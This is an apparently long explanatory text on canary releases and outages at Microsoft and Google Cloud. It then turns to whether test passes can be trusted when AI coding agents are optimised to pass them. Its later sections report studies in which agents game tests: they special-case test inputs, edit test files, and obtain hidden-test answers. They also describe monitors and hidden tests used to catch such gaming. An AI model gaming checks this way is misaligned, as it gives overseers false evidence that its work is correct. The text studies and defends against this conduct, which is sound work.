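Before each stage, the team has to decide who will get the change, which measures to compare, how long to wait and what result will stop the release.

The machines in the canary group should resemble the rest. In a large service, some machines are overloaded or run different system software, so a difference between the groups may come from the machines rather than the new version. Google suggests using a larger canary group to reduce this problem. The groups can also affect each other. If both use the same database and the new version overloads it, both get slower and the comparison shows no difference. The team therefore needs fixed limits as well, such as a minimum share of successful requests.

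Google recommends comparing no more than about a dozen measures, chosen for how well they reflect problems users would notice. For a website, these are mainly failed requests and response times. Processor use is less helpful because it often rises without harming anyone. Extra measures also make false alarms more likely. If twelve independent measures each raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons, 46% of harmless changes will trigger at least one false alarm.

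The right waiting time depends partly on how often the team releases. A team that releases 20 times a day can't watch each release for a week, especially if it follows Google's strong advice to run only one canary at a time. Time of day also matters, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load and a canary that runs overnight would miss them. Google suggests starting with a small group and watching for obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes, then checking subtler measures in a later, larger stage.

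Software can make the final decision about a release. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. It needs at least five minutes of data, compares the canary with the control on each measure, and returns a fail if any check fails. A separate release tool then continues the release, reverses the change or alerts a person. The system's verdict doesn't include a probability, so the people who build release tools don't have to decide how to act on one.

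The system also learns what is normal for each service, so engineers don't have to set limits by hand. The risk is that if someone keeps retrying a release that fails because of a dangerous anomaly, the system eventually treats the anomaly as normal and lets the release proceed.

### How small a problem a canary can detect

Large problems show up quickly, but small ones need a surprising amount of traffic. Suppose that a share *p* of requests fails on the old version and a larger share *q* on the new one. If both groups receive the same number of requests, each needs about:

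```
       (1.645 + 0.842)²  ×  [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ]
n  =  ──────────────────────────────────────────────
                        (q − p)²
```

The number 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, so a harmless change would set off an alarm in one comparison out of 20. The number 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real rise of this size at 80%. The table gives the results for an old version that fails 0.10% of requests:

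| Failure rate of the new version | Requests needed in each group | Time at 10,000 requests an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | About 830 | 5 minutes |
| 0.20% | About 18,500 | Just under 2 hours |
| 0.15% | About 62,000 | 6 hours |
| 0.11% | About 1.3 million | 130 hours |

A tenfold rise in errors can therefore be detected within minutes, while a rise of one tenth takes more than five days. Using all the other servers as the control shortens the wait somewhat. If the canary gets 5% of the traffic and the control gets the other 95%, detecting the smallest rise in the table takes about 710,000 canary requests, or 71 hours at the same rate. Giving the new version half of all traffic would produce an answer much sooner, but it would expose half of the users to any fault.

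These times assume the team compares the results once, at the end. If it checks every few minutes and stops at the first apparent difference, it will reject more than 5% of harmless changes unless it makes the test stricter.

A canary that serves 10,000 requests without a failure can still have a true failure rate of about 0.03%, which would cause about 300 failures in the next million requests. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability that all 10,000 requests succeed is (1 − *r*)^10,000, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.03%.

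### The double charge in a canary

Suppose the shop takes 200,000 orders a day and sends 5% of them to the agent's new version. For one order in 1,000, the payment service takes the money and its reply then gets lost. One day of the canary would produce roughly these results:

| | Old version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Customers who see an error page | 190 (0.10%) | 0 |
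| Orders charged twice | 0 | 10 |

The error rate falls, as it did in the experiment with injected failures, so a shop that compared only failed requests would release the faulty version to everyone. More traffic would only make the improvement look more certain.

If the shop counts the charges for each order instead, a canary of about 3,000 orders has a 95% chance of including at least one double charge. If the shop stopped the release at that point, it would have a few customers to refund, compared with about 200 a day after a full release.

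### How Gandalf traces failures to a release

Large services rarely have just one release under way. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, report that Azure had more than 300 deployments a day and that about 45% of its clusters, or groups of servers, received several on the same day. When servers start to fail, engineers need to know which of these deployments is responsible, if any. Microsoft built Gandalf to work this out and stop the faulty one:

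1. Gandalf groups similar error messages and uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each kind should occur. It flags a count that is more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
2. Each fault on a server counts as a vote against every component installed there before the fault, and as a veto in favour of any component installed after it.
3. Gandalf turns these counts into a score for each component, giving more weight to faults that came soon after installation.
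4. It drops a suspect if fewer than 80% of the servers with the fault had received that component in the relevant period.
5. It gradually reduces the scores of older releases, so that a new fault doesn't count against a component that has run well for weeks.
6. A statistical model trained on past cases decides whether to stop the release, based on how many servers, clusters and customers the fault affects.

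The score in the third step is:

```
score  =  sum over i of   wᵢ × log[ (Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1) ]
```

*P* is the number of faults in a given period after installation, and *B* is the number in the 72 hours before it. Gandalf uses four periods, each with a weight *w*: 1 hour (8), 24 hours (4), 72 hours (2) and all the time since installation (1).

For example, suppose 40 servers crash within an hour of receiving a new network driver, two days after they all received a monitoring program. No such crashes happened before either installation. The crashes fall within all four periods after the driver's installation, so the driver scores 15 × log 41. They fall within only the two longest periods after the monitoring program's installation, so that program scores 3 × log 41. Gandalf would identify the driver as the likely cause. But if 30 similar crashes had occurred in the three days before the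 driver arrived, the fraction would be 11/31, its logarithm would be negative, and something else would be more likely to be the cause.

A fast part of Gandalf analyzes the hour before and the hour after each installation and gives a result in about five minutes. A slower part covers 30 days. In one case, servers crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their networking software, because the update had skipped the firmware on one hardware model. Gandalf traced the crashes to that update even though many other updates were under way.

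Gandalf can attribute a failure to the wrong update. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder without causing any immediate trouble. A customer's later update failed because it needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update.

### How good Gandalf's record is

Li and colleagues report that in 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' machines. About 92% of its alarms were correct. They report a recall (the share of real problems it caught) of 100%, but they counted a miss only if a bad release of this kind caused a high-impact outage, so any smaller problems Gandalf missed don't lower the figure.

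For the services that manage Azure, Gandalf's reported recall is 99.8% over more than 1,200 deployments, but this figure seems to measure something other than the share of real problems caught. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 real problems, or about 95%. The 99.8% matches the share of all deployments in which it missed nothing, which would be high for any system if bad deployments were rare.

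One of the two misses happened because the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component reported a general timeout instead of a specific error. So a code change that reports errors vaguely, or hides them as the shop's retry does, also makes the release harder to monitor.

Microsoft's own engineers reported the figures, and they had no comparable set of releases without Gandalf. Still, one case suggests that Gandalf could detect problems people would have dismissed. It stopped an update in the canary regions, but the team responsible said the failures were unrelated to their work, and a release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions, and this time the team investigated and found that their update was at fault. A fix was already in place by the time customers there complained.

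### Reversing a release automatically

Stopping a release protects people who haven't received it, but those who have need the old version back. Restoring it can be automatic and routine. According to paddo, Stripe released changes to its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases (18%) after they failed their checks. Stripe didn't say how many of the reversals were false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how many releases were bad. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that Waze, the navigation app company, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, but doesn't explain how Waze arrived at this figure.

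The release system can also have faults. In September 2020, Microsoft meant to send an update for its sign-in service to an internal test ring that held no customer data, but a defect in the release system sent it to every ring at once, as ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports. Engineers noticed the problem within five minutes, but automatic reversal failed because the same defect had corrupted the records needed for it. They had to restore the old settings by hand. For much of the outage, only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded, according to Microsoft's figures, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020). Microsoft later began rehearsing reversals more often, which is a sensible precaution for any team that depends on them.

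### Several changes in one release

A team that runs one two-hour canary at a time can make at most 12 releases a day. If developers and agents produce 120 changes a day, each release has to contain about ten. If 1% of changes are faulty, about 10% of these releases will contain at least one fault. With 50 changes per release, that share rises to about 39%, and reversing a release because of one faulty change also removes 49 others that may be fine.

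The team then has to find which change caused the failure. If one change alone is responsible, the team can release half of the changes, see whether the problem returns and keep halving, which takes up to six rounds for 50 changes. Separate feature switches make this much quicker. Both methods are harder to use when two changes fail only in combination. Gandalf stopped one update late in its release, in a region in the south of France, because the update exposed a compatibility fault that another component had introduced. The problem affected only three customer subscriptions.

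A single change can also go out through many services' releases. Uber analysed 500,000 changes to code that its services share and found that 1.4% of them affected more than 100 services. Each service may run its own canary, but a rare fault could cause too few errors in any one canary to trigger a reversal. Adding up the errors across all services that received the change would make the fault easier to detect.

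### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Microsoft blamed "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" in a statement quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), so the outage is evidence about staged release rather than AI-written code.

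The outage began with a fix for the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft's online services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) gives the account of Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president. Microsoft started releasing the fix in July and extended it worldwide over several weeks. It then ran for more than three months without visible problems. But under certain loads, a defect in the fix made tasks on a server compete for the same internal lock until the machine stopped responding. Newer machines with more processor cores were more vulnerable. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, and a different pattern of traffic.

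Several conditions coincided on the day of the outage. About 15 hours earlier, in a routine move, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had shifted to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Lamanna attributes this to an unrelated issue the day before, while El Cronista (2026), summarising Microsoft's later report, attributes it to maintenance. Then traffic in the United States reached its daily peak.

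If all servers are equal, losing 14% of them means each remaining server has to carry about 16% more, even before the extra Teams traffic. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's systems redirected their requests to others, which then also failed. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that a separate fault disabled the safeguards that should have kept the problem within one part of the network.

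Each stage of the release had tested the fix only under the conditions at the time. Waiting longer is a weak remedy, because 100 days without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3% a day, or about one failure a month, by the same reasoning as for a clean run of requests. Even that calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. Gandalf monitors a release for at most 90 days, so a similar system would probably have stopped monitoring before the fix failed.

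A load test could have exposed the defect if it had used the newest machines, added the traffic of a relocated service and removed some servers. Microsoft expects to lose some capacity at times and to move traffic between gateways, so testing both together at peak load would have been reasonable, although with so many possible combinations, the right one is easier to identify in hindsight.

The delay also made recovery harder. According to IBTimes UK, Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a defect from months earlier, so engineers had to prepare a new update that restored the old behaviour. Servers that came back online received so many waiting requests that they stopped responding again. Each server had to be taken out of service, restarted, updated, restarted again and returned to service. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports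 that Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller, separate parts. This should reduce the number of people affected by such a defect, although it would not catch the defect earlier.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

In the Microsoft case, the faulty code ran for months before conditions made it fail. The faulty code behind a Google Cloud outage did not run at all during its release. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reposts Google's incident report, which describes a change of 29 May 2025 to the program that checks whether requests are within a customer's limits. The change went out region by region without trouble, because the new code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared in the data, and none did during the release.

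On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's system copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so the program crashed repeatedly worldwide. Google (2025) reports that the outage lasted three hours.

The team had released the code gradually, but the data that activated it spread everywhere at once. The network company Cloudflare had a similar outage in November 2025, according to paddo, when an automatically generated file grew larger than its software could handle. A team that releases code in stages therefore also needs to stage the release of data and settings that can change the code's behaviour. Google promised to spread this kind of data gradually, with enough time to detect problems.

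Google's report also says that a feature switch would have let the company catch the fault in staging. That is true only if staging also had a policy that made the new code run. Turning the switch on region by region could have limited the damage if the blank policy had arrived while only a few regions had it on, but not after every region did. During the release, the team could have checked a coverage report to see whether the new lines had run.

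Recovery was much faster than in Microsoft's case because engineers had built in an emergency control to turn off the new check. They identified the cause within 10 minutes and applied the control everywhere within 40. The largest regions took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database. The program lacked randomised waits between attempts, a flaw similar to the shop's immediate retries.

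### Changes that cannot be undone

A rollback can't recall sent messages or payments, or restore deleted data. A company also can't remove a version of a phone app that people have already installed. paddo recommends releasing risky app features switched off, so the company can turn them on gradually and off again if necessary.

If a new version deletes a database column that the old version reads, reinstalling the old version won't work. Teams usually add the replacement column first and keep both until they are sure they won't need to go back. The old version must also be able to read any data the new one has written in the meantime. The team can check this beforehand by running the old version on a copy of that data.

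When the team can't restore the earlier state, it needs a correction ready before the release. The shop could write and test code that finds and refunds double charges. That code also needs protection against repeated actions, or a lost reply might cause a double refund. The first stage should be small enough for the team to correct every case, and the team should check each stage's payment records before starting the next.

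### Harm that appears slowly

Some faults cause no errors at first. A program may use slightly more memory each hour until it crashes days later. A customer may not notice a double charge until the card statement arrives. If the shop relied on complaints to detect double charges, a six-hour canary would end long before the first complaint.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic described three changes that had made its programming tool Claude Code worse. According to paddo, one reduced the model's reasoning to save time, another had a bug that discarded the model's earlier thinking, and the third told the model to be less wordy. Anthropic's evaluations showed no decline during several weeks of testing, but users complained for weeks about the quality of the results. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods, more evaluations and gradual releases.

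A gradual release helps detect slow harm only if a comparison group remains. Once everyone has the change, the team can only compare before with after, and other things will have changed too. The team could keep a small share of users on the old version for several weeks and compare refunds, complaints or cancelled subscriptions between the two groups. This is easiest with a feature switch, since the team can continue to release other changes to both groups. If the change is good, the users kept on the old version miss out on an improvement during that time. Keeping a comparison group also would not have prevented Microsoft's outage, in which the harm was sudden.

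### Staged release of AI-written changes

At a conference in June 2026, Vercel's chief executive said that AI agents triggered more than half of about six million deployments a day, up from less than 3% six months earlier. According to paddo, who reports the figure, it includes previews that the public never uses. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its releases. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen present the canaries as protection for when AI writes more of the company's code. They had not yet seen quality fall, which they attribute to careful human inspection.

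These figures show that companies use staged release for AI-written code, but not how many of its faults they catch this way. In a survey that paddo cites, 78% of 200 engineering leaders reported more incidents that they could trace to AI-written code, but their answers don't show which incidents a canary stopped or missed. The low incident rates that Adams and colleagues report for RADAR are for changes that Meta had selected as safe.

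Canaries may work less well on agents' changes. Strong agents tend to get the main case right but miss a rarer one, and failures in rare cases take the most traffic to detect. An agent that tries to make errors disappear may also improve the measure that the canary compares.

A company could measure this with its own records. For each change, it would note whether an agent or a person wrote it, the stage at which it was reversed, if any, whether the fault was real, and whether any fault appeared after full release. It should compare changes of similar risk, since agents may get easier tasks. If 1% of people's changes and 2% of agents' were reversed because of faults, about 1,800 changes from each would be enough to detect the difference, by the formula above. Faults that get past every stage are probably much rarer, so comparing their rates would take many more changes.

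## Keeping the result trustworthy when the model works towards it

The checks described so far are most informative when the author of a change isn't working specifically to pass them. A pass is evidence because correct changes pass more often than wrong ones, so anything that helps wrong changes pass weakens that evidence. Teams often weaken it unintentionally, for example by generating many patches and keeping one that passes, or by telling an agent to keep working until the tests pass. The model's developer may also have rewarded it for passing tests during training. These practices can produce more correct changes, but also more wrong ones that pass the tests.

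### Four ways to get an undeserved pass

An agent can overfit without deceiving anyone, by writing code that works in the cases it can test and fails in others. The retry in the invented shop example overfits in this way.

An agent can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. It can also alter the tests by editing or deleting them, or by changing the program that runs them. Researchers call both of these reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend. An agent or a team can also keep trying until a patch passes, even if every attempt is honest.

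*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a file parser to an operating system kernel. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked each kind of query separately, and the hidden tests combined them. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with over 25,000.

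One agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, which is plainly special-casing. But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking because, they argue, the task description already required the features to work together. An agent that tried to combine them and failed would produce the same gap. The figures therefore show how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code, but give little evidence of why.

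### What repeated attempts do to a pass

Suppose a model never solves a certain task, and the tests accept each of its wrong patches with a probability of 10%. The probability that at least one of *N* independent attempts passes is:

```
P(at least one pass)  =  1 − (1 − 0.10)^N
```

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41% for five attempts, 65% for ten and 88% for 20. A team that sees only the patch that passed cannot tell that the model can't do the task.

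Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that also covers tasks the model can sometimes solve. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is correct, *a* the share of correct patches that pass and *f* the false acceptance rate. If the team submits the first patch that passes, then:

```
                           p × a
P(submit a correct one) =  ─────  ×  [ 1 − (1 − s)^N ]      where  s = p × a + (1 − p) × f
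                             s
```

The fraction is the probability that a passing patch is correct, as calculated earlier for submitted changes in general. More attempts make it more likely that some patch will pass, but on a given task they don't make a passing patch more likely to be correct.

Across many tasks, the worth of a pass actually falls. Imagine 100 tasks, of which the model solves 60 half the time and the other 40 never. The tests pass every correct patch and 10% of wrong ones:

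| Attempts allowed | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| 3 | 50 | 16 | 76% |
| 5 | 54 | 22 | 71% |
| 20 | 55 | 41 | 57% |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first five attempts. After that, the tasks that still haven't passed are mostly ones the model can't solve, so further attempts produce almost nothing except false acceptances.

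Real attempts are not independent. The 10% may be an average over a few tasks whose tests accept almost any patch and many whose tests accept no wrong patch. In that case, 20 attempts will produce undeserved passes on not much more than 10% of tasks. The same effect applies to correct answers. In one of Iyengar's examples, a model solved the average maths problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts, but it solved only 61%. However, an agent that reads each failure message can adapt its next patch to the tests, so its chance of an undeserved pass may rise with every attempt.

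### How often agents game tests

To measure gaming, a researcher has to know that a pass is undeserved. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tasks impossible by altering a test to contradict the task description, for example by changing one expected value. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass meant that the agent had broken these instructions.

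OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench when one value in the tests was altered, and 54% when the tests contained two contradictory assertions. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems whose tests had one altered value. To pass, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also used less obvious methods, such as special-casing.

These rates come from tasks that agents had no honest way to pass, so they are much higher than one would expect in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard contest problems, most of which had valid solutions, and left the test files open to the agent. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 special-cased the tests in 0.7% of its solutions and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the test program once. In 20.7% of its solutions, Claude Code also used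 a shortcut that worked on many inputs but not all, and that could pass for an honest best effort.

On the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, special-casing rates ranged from 22% to 44%. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the direction agrees with the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that bad tests encourage gaming. Teams therefore have a practical reason to fix tests that reject correct changes.

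Evidence is mixed on whether newer models game tasks more often. In a May 2026 revision that added models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues found no clear overall trend over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers five sets of longer agent tasks and reports that confirmed violations generally became more common with successive releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 arrived. According to the paper, the rates also depend on the opportunities for violations in each task, and the setups differed in whether agents could access the network or the project's history. Both results could be true if newer models game easy problems less, because they can solve them, and game harder ones more.

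METR (2026) shows how much an evaluation's conclusion can depend on how cheating is treated. In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some cases, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

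| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

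### Test results as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored with a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Tests are a convenient source of rewards because a computer can run them millions of times without a person judging the results.

Jain describes DeepSWE, an agent that learned from tests alone. It practised on 4,500 tasks and received a reward of 1 if its patch passed all the selected tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Over 200 training steps, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 23% to 42%. None of the practice tasks came from projects in that benchmark, so the agent had learned more than how to pass particular tests.

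A single reward of 0 or 1 does not identify which of the agent's dozens of actions helped. An agent may fix a bug by luck and then act aimlessly until time runs out, and the reward would encourage those aimless actions too. The DeepSWE team therefore ignored any attempt that reached a limit before the agent chose to submit. In a trial with a smaller model, training collapsed without this rule.

If gaming the tests earns the same reward as a correct patch, training will encourage both. A team can watch for this by keeping a stricter set of tests out of the reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a lenient evaluator supplies the reward and a strict one only audits the results. If the lenient pass rate rises while the strict pass rate stays flat, the model is learning to exploit the difference between the two evaluators. The audit is no longer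 independent once its results are used in the reward.

### Judges that do not run the code

A learned judge scores a patch without running it. This avoids setting up each project, and the judge can rank two patches that both pass the tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes drawbacks, including that such judges are less reliable and can be swayed by surface features such as style.

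Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge to read the full record of an agent's work and estimate the probability that the patch is correct. They had it choose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, and compared it with methods that run machine-written tests:

| Method of choosing | Issues resolved, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Issues resolved, Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
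| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, runs generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, runs generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, judge | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, judge | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The best judge clearly beat the generated tests, which in one case did worse than taking a single attempt. But DeepSWE's tests did slightly better than its judge, so the result depends more on how good each method is than on whether it runs the code.

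SWE-RM also depends heavily on running code. Shum and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of attempts labelled by test results, and judges trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew. The record it reads can include the output of commands the agent ran. The official tests then determined whether its choices were right, so if it had learned to repeat any of the tests' mistakes, those mistakes would raise its score.

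Other judges show a similar range. The judge in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts the contents of a test report. Using it to choose among eight candidates raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier judges reached about 59.5%. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a general-purpose model chose among three patches, each from a different model. Its choices had a success rate of 78.2%, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 84.4% for a perfect choice, so it achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

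Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on maths answers and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking a majority of nine votes raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote improved the results.

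Combining a judge with tests worked better than either alone in two studies. One is Jain's experiment, described at the start. In the other, Shum and colleagues used both as a training reward. Each patch received the judge's score, plus one point if it resolved the issue. A passing patch therefore always ranked at least as high as a failing one, and the judge's score determined the order within each group. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. With the judge alone, the agent improved faster at first but levelled off lower.

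A judge that is good at choosing between patches may still be bad at providing rewards for training. Two early versions of the judge SWE-RM improved the choice of patches by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training with one of them collapsed. That version often scored wrong patches high and right ones low. Such errors do little harm when only the top patch is used, but they mislead a model that learns from every score.

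### Safeguards and what they cost

**Tests the author cannot see or edit.** When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate of successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their ordinary performance and prevented the most direct method of cheating, but they could still special-case the tests. Hidden tests are safest on a separate machine that reports only whether the code passed, because GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about some tests that were supposed to be hidden.

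A fresh environment removes anything the agent changed outside its patch, such as altered tools or leftover files. It should also lack the project's later history, which may contain the published fix. Using fresh environments takes more computing time. DeepSWE's training ran 512 sealed environments at once, which crashed the software managing them until the team spread the work over many machines. The five-minute limit reduced the maximum time per run from the official 30 minutes, but failed a few patches only because they were slow.

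Having someone other than the code's author write the tests, as ExecCritic does, protects against the author's misunderstandings as well as against gaming. The test writer should work from the stated purpose of the change so that the tests don't enforce faults in the code. The tests may still reject some correct changes.

**Limits on attempts.** In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. A team can choose its limit by running the agent on a small set of tasks with known answers and noting when new passes stop being correct. It should also record how many attempts each accepted patch took, because a pass on the 18th attempt is weaker evidence that the patch is correct than a pass on the first.

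Agents also need the option to stop and ask for human help when they can't complete a task honestly. This option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on the tasks with contradictory assertions, but slightly lowered ordinary performance. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. The strictest wording of the instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating, from 92% to 1% on short problems but only from 66% to 54% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

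A widening gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests is a warning that agents are fitting the visible tests, but it doesn't prove that any particular patch does so. Of 14 solutions in *EvilGenie* that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both sets of tests, so comparing pass rates would not reveal them.

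Hidden tests become less reliable when their results guide further attempts, even if the agent never sees the tests themselves. Suppose that in the earlier example with 20 attempts, hidden tests catch 80% of the wrong patches that pass the visible ones. If the team runs the hidden tests once, at the end, it accepts about 55 correct patches and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of accepted patches are correct. If the agent tries again after every hidden failure, the team accepts about 59 correct patches and 14 wrong ones, so only 80% are correct.

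A team can also have a language model check the agent's code or records for gaming. Such model judges did well on contest problems in *EvilGenie*, though there were only 12 cases to find. In *ImpossibleBench* they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on such inspection after the fact. METR also warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection, so a low count of detected cases is ambiguous.

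### Conditions for trusting a consequence signal

A consequence signal deserves trust as evidence about a change if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | A check for the shop's repaired payment code |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The author of the change cannot influence the test, the expected result or the report | Someone else writes the test, which counts charges in the payment service's own records |
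| Sensitivity | The result would be different if an important fault were present | Remove the idempotency key and confirm that the test fails |
| Relevance | The run resembles the conditions of real use | Lose and delay replies at realistic loads, using the payment service's test system |
| Timeliness | The result arrives while the team can still prevent or repair the harm | Count charges within minutes of the first canary orders |

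Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. A hidden test is fully independent, but it can't detect the double charge if its stand-in never loses a reply. Microsoft's load tests before its November outage were timely but too unlike real use. Customers' complaints about their card statements are independent, sensitive and relevant, but they arrive weeks too late.

The conditions often conflict. Real use provides the most relevant evidence but exposes users to any fault in the change. A quick test on a developer's machine avoids that risk but resembles real use least. A team can let agents use fast, visible tests as a guide while they work, then decide whether to accept a change using slower checks that the agents do not control.

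### The firmest evidence, or one more proxy

Those who regard execution as the firmest evidence available can argue that it shows what the program did. A confident explanation or tidy code can sway a reader or a model trained to judge code, but it can't change whether the program crashed. Anyone can repeat the run, and people can correct a wrong test once someone finds it. The rival methods also depend on execution. SWE-RM was trained on test results, and Zhao and colleagues exposed the weakness of visible tests by running other tests. Jain accordingly treats execution as objective feedback for training and evaluating agents.

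The opposing view is that a test result is an objective record of the run but only a proxy for what the user wants. Someone chose the inputs, the environment and the oracle, and a model that works towards a pass will find whatever those choices left out. *SpecBench* supports this view. Nearly all the agents looked equally good on the visible tests, but the hidden tests revealed large differences. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap. Hidden tests are also a finite selection, so they only postpone the problem if developers start to optimise for them.

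Both views are compatible with the measurements because they concern different uses of the same result. If the oracle is sound, a failed run is very strong evidence of a fault, however hard the author tried to make it pass. A pass is weaker evidence the more opportunities the author had to aim for it. The proxy view is therefore safer when a team is deciding whether to accept an agent's change, and the case for execution is strongest when the team runs the code to find out what is wrong.
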